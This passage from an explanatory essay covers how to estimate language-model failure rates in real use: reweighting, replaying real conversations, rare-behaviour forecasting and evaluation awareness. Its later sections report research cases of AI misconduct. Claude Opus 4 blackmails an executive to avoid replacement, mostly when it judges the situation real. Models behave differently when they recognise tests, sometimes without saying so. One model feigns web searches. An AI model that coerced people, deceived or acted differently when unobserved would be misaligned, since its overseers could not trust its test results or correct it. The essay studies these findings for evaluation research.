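The suite's 5% is wrong for both organisations, because neither receives the suite's mix of requests. The law firm's estimate depends almost entirely on the 500 legal prompts, so it is less precise than an estimate based on all 4,000. Its 95% interval is about 9% to 14%, or about 5% to 18% if those prompts come from 25 templates.

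The unknown failure rate for Portuguese legal requests may hardly matter to the general service. If these requests make up 0.1% of its traffic, even a 100% failure rate on them would change the overall rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. But for a tenants' association that handles only these requests, the overall failure rate is also unknown, and reweighting doesn't help estimate it.

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each subgroup is the same in real use as in the test. The three worst legal templates, which account for 12% of the test's legal prompts, had a failure rate of 55%, compared with 6% for the others. If questions like those in the three templates make up 30% of the law firm's legal requests, the failure rate for legal requests is 21% and the firm's overall failure rate is 19%. The firm could treat such questions as a separate subgroup, but it would need to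 know how often its lawyers ask them.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a similar correction for safety tests. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of prompts that a model passes or fails. They suggest multiplying that share by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

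Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

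The last column applies the formula to the published refusal rates and prevalences. Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. The formula gives those values if the two prevalences are swapped, so their table seems to contain a mix-up. Either way, the most common category is at least 800 times as frequent as the rarest, although all the refusal rates are above 80%.

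The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests about self-harm as often as it refuses the benchmark's, but a person in distress may write very differently from a tester. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be harmless. Yu and colleagues warn against equating refusal rates with what happens in the world.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that testers should assess reliability for particular users. Software engineers call the distribution of requests and conditions that a group of users produces that group's operational profile. In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user should expect about 87% correct answers if nine-tenths of their tasks resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, and about 59% if the proportions are reversed.

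Users can also disagree about what counts as a failure. A tenant may be happy with an answer that cites nothing, while a lawyer needs the court judgment cited. Zhao therefore recommends specifying together who the users are, what counts as a failure and how much confidence is required. For example, a company might accept a customer-support model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. If the conversations are independent and come from real use, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. Zhao proposes this approach for research and has not yet tested it as a whole.

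### Prompts chosen because they provoke failure

Testers often look for failures. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard. The lesson helps find weaknesses, but the learner's error rate in it is a poor estimate of their error rate on ordinary roads.

The number of faults that testers find can be just as misleading. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

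Suppose testers included the three worst legal templates because an earlier model had failed on them, and only 2% of real legal requests resemble them. The failure rate for real legal requests would then be about 7%, although the test gives 12%. Testers who know these shares can correct the estimate by weighting each outcome:

weight = share of such requests in real use / share of such prompts in the test.

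Answers to the three templates get a weight of 2/12 and the others get 98/88, which lowers the estimate to 7%. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It doesn't work if nobody knows how common the provocative requests are, or if the testers left out some kinds of request.

Choosing prompts by an earlier model's failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts that each received a bad answer, but the model fails on each only one time in ten. If the developer submitted them to the same model again, it would fail on around 100, which would look like a 90% improvement. The collection also lacks prompts that the old model handled well but a new one might not.

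Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, provide rates for both provocative prompts and ordinary use. The provocative prompts came from real conversations in which a model had misbehaved. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour | Failures on provocative prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
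|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11 |

On the provocative prompts, the model produced graphic violence two and a half times as often as sexual content. In real use, it produced graphic violence about an eighth as often as sexual content. The rate on the provocative prompts was about 60 times the real-use rate for sexual content and 1,200 times for violence, so no single conversion factor would give the real-use rates for both.

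### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues take conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. This way, they don't have to write or select prompts. Another AI model with fixed instructions checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing sexual content. They predict that each behaviour will occur after release at the same rate as in these replies. Once the new model is in use, they run the same checks on its real replies.

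If real conversations were replayed, the tenant would not have to combine 12% and 2%, because real requests already have all their features. If Portuguese legal requests make up 0.1% of a general service's traffic, 200,000 replayed conversations would include about 200 of them.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Williams and colleagues fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results, but after its release, because they had improved the replay software in the meantime. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

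The researchers compared how well replaying and the provocative prompts predicted changes in nine kinds of prohibited content. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the provocative prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, replaying was right in 20 of 27 cases and the provocative prompts in 16. Three of the provocative prompts' six misses on the larger changes involved extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, but the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18.

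Across 60 predictions for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, so even a crude method can get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replaying and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues expected replaying to be more accurate than that assumption overall, but it wasn't. Replaying was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the other 9. Since nobody knows before a release which rates will change, a forecaster should consider both predictions. The behaviour closest to inventing a source is stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it isn't. For that behaviour, replaying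 predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2's rate was 268, and the actual rate was 322.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replaying predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

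To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference between the result and the model's real rate must come from the replay environment, for instance because a tool responds differently. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently on its own conversations than on GPT-5.2's, the change in conversations must be the cause. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If the environment had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking.

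Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference between the replay software and the software for real traffic. They have since corrected it. Tools remain a problem, because developers can't safely let an unreleased model delete real files. In a separate experiment with coding work by OpenAI employees, another AI model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original session, a third model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

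Changes in traffic can also make estimates wrong. A typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during that time. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce this error.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. A tenants' association could similarly replay questions that its members had agreed to share.

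### Forecasting rare behaviours

Replaying can easily miss rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. But a prompt that hasn't yet produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful one. They then use the riskiest test prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a larger set.

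Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
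|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts, with −ln(−ln p) on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts at least that risky on the other. They assume a straight line because of extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples usually follow one of three patterns. They use one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

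The 2.1% is the chance of a harmful answer each time someone submits the riskiest prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error in the probabilities themselves was below 2 percentage points, so the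 worst misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities.

The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The method's results can still change a lot with the choice of test prompts, because only ten of them determine the line.

These forecasts assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. They help when a deployment is much larger than the test, but they don't correct for a different mix of requests or for attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked them only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

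### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own conversations and judge whether each was real or a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of standard test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It had much more difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones.

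These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when someone asks, but they don't show whether it thinks about testing while it answers. It explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming or cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a prediction only if it changes how the model behaves. *Agentic Misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The researchers ran one version 500 times in which they told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test.

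| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The situation is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |

In the other 13.8% of runs, the model reached no conclusion. Pooling the two groups in the table gives a blackmail rate of 19%, which matches neither group's rate. If the model believed such a situation was real when it came up in real use, 55% would be the better prediction. But Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had hardly any other way to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. It also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour. The same line of thought might lead a model both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail.

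Researchers have tried to change a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved more in some scenarios. Anthropic later did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere, according to its system card (the safety report published with the model), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The increase may mean that the tests understate how much the model cooperates with misuse after deployment. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case this reasoning would also occur in real use.

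Results for other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the answers of openly available models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The effect may depend on the kind of test the model infers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than as a test of safety. A model that mistakes a tenant's question for a test of ability might likewise be more likely to supply a citation, whether or not it knows one.

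Testers can't rule out that a model knows it is being tested just because it doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned testing without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant awareness of testing that the model doesn't always express.

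A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every mention of testing they could find in one model's reasoning, it still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. For a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. The models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that such a gap can exist without any visible sign.

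A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make the test a worse predictor of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a tenant's question sounds like an exam question, it will probably sound like one in real use too, so the test still represents that use. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is a bigger problem because real users never encounter that environment.

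### Why more test prompts don't close the gap

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested. The tests were many similar versions of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the other versions as tests too, without saying so, according to the system card quoted by Simon Willison. Adding more versions of the same scenarios would not have solved this problem, because the model could have recognised those as well.

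Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts. The failure rate that testers measure is then

measured rate = a × (rate on recognised prompts) + (1 − a) × (rate on unrecognised prompts).

If the model recognises 99% of legal prompts as tests and the measured rate is exactly 12%, the rate on unrecognised prompts could be anything from 0 to 100%. At 0%, the rate on recognised prompts would be 12.1%, and at 100%, it would be 11.1%. Running a million more prompts of the same kind would measure the 12% more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range. Testers could narrow it if they knew which prompts the model hadn't recognised, but the model may recognise a test without saying so. The unrecognised prompts may also be unusual in other ways.

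Testers can represent any difference between test prompts and real requests as an unknown effect on the log-odds of failure, as they did for the interaction between law and Portuguese. Suppose they wrote the 200 Portuguese legal prompts, of which the model failed 9%, and that the effect of moving to real use has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving to real use would then typically multiply or divide the odds of failure by up to about 1.6.

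| Test prompts, 9% failing | 95% range for more such prompts | 95% range for real requests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% to 14% | 3% to 23% |
| 2,000 | 8% to 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 200,000 | 8.9% to 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

After the first few hundred prompts, almost all the uncertainty comes from the difference between the test and real use. Developers can estimate how large that difference tends to be by comparing earlier models' test results with their failure rates after release. If they find that the tests usually understate failures, the mean of the effect should be above 0, which would raise the tenant's credence.

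Testing on real requests avoids most of this uncertainty. If the developer replayed 200 randomly chosen Portuguese legal requests under realistic conditions and 9% of the answers failed, the estimated range for the failure rate would be about 6% to 14%, narrower than the range from 200,000 test prompts.
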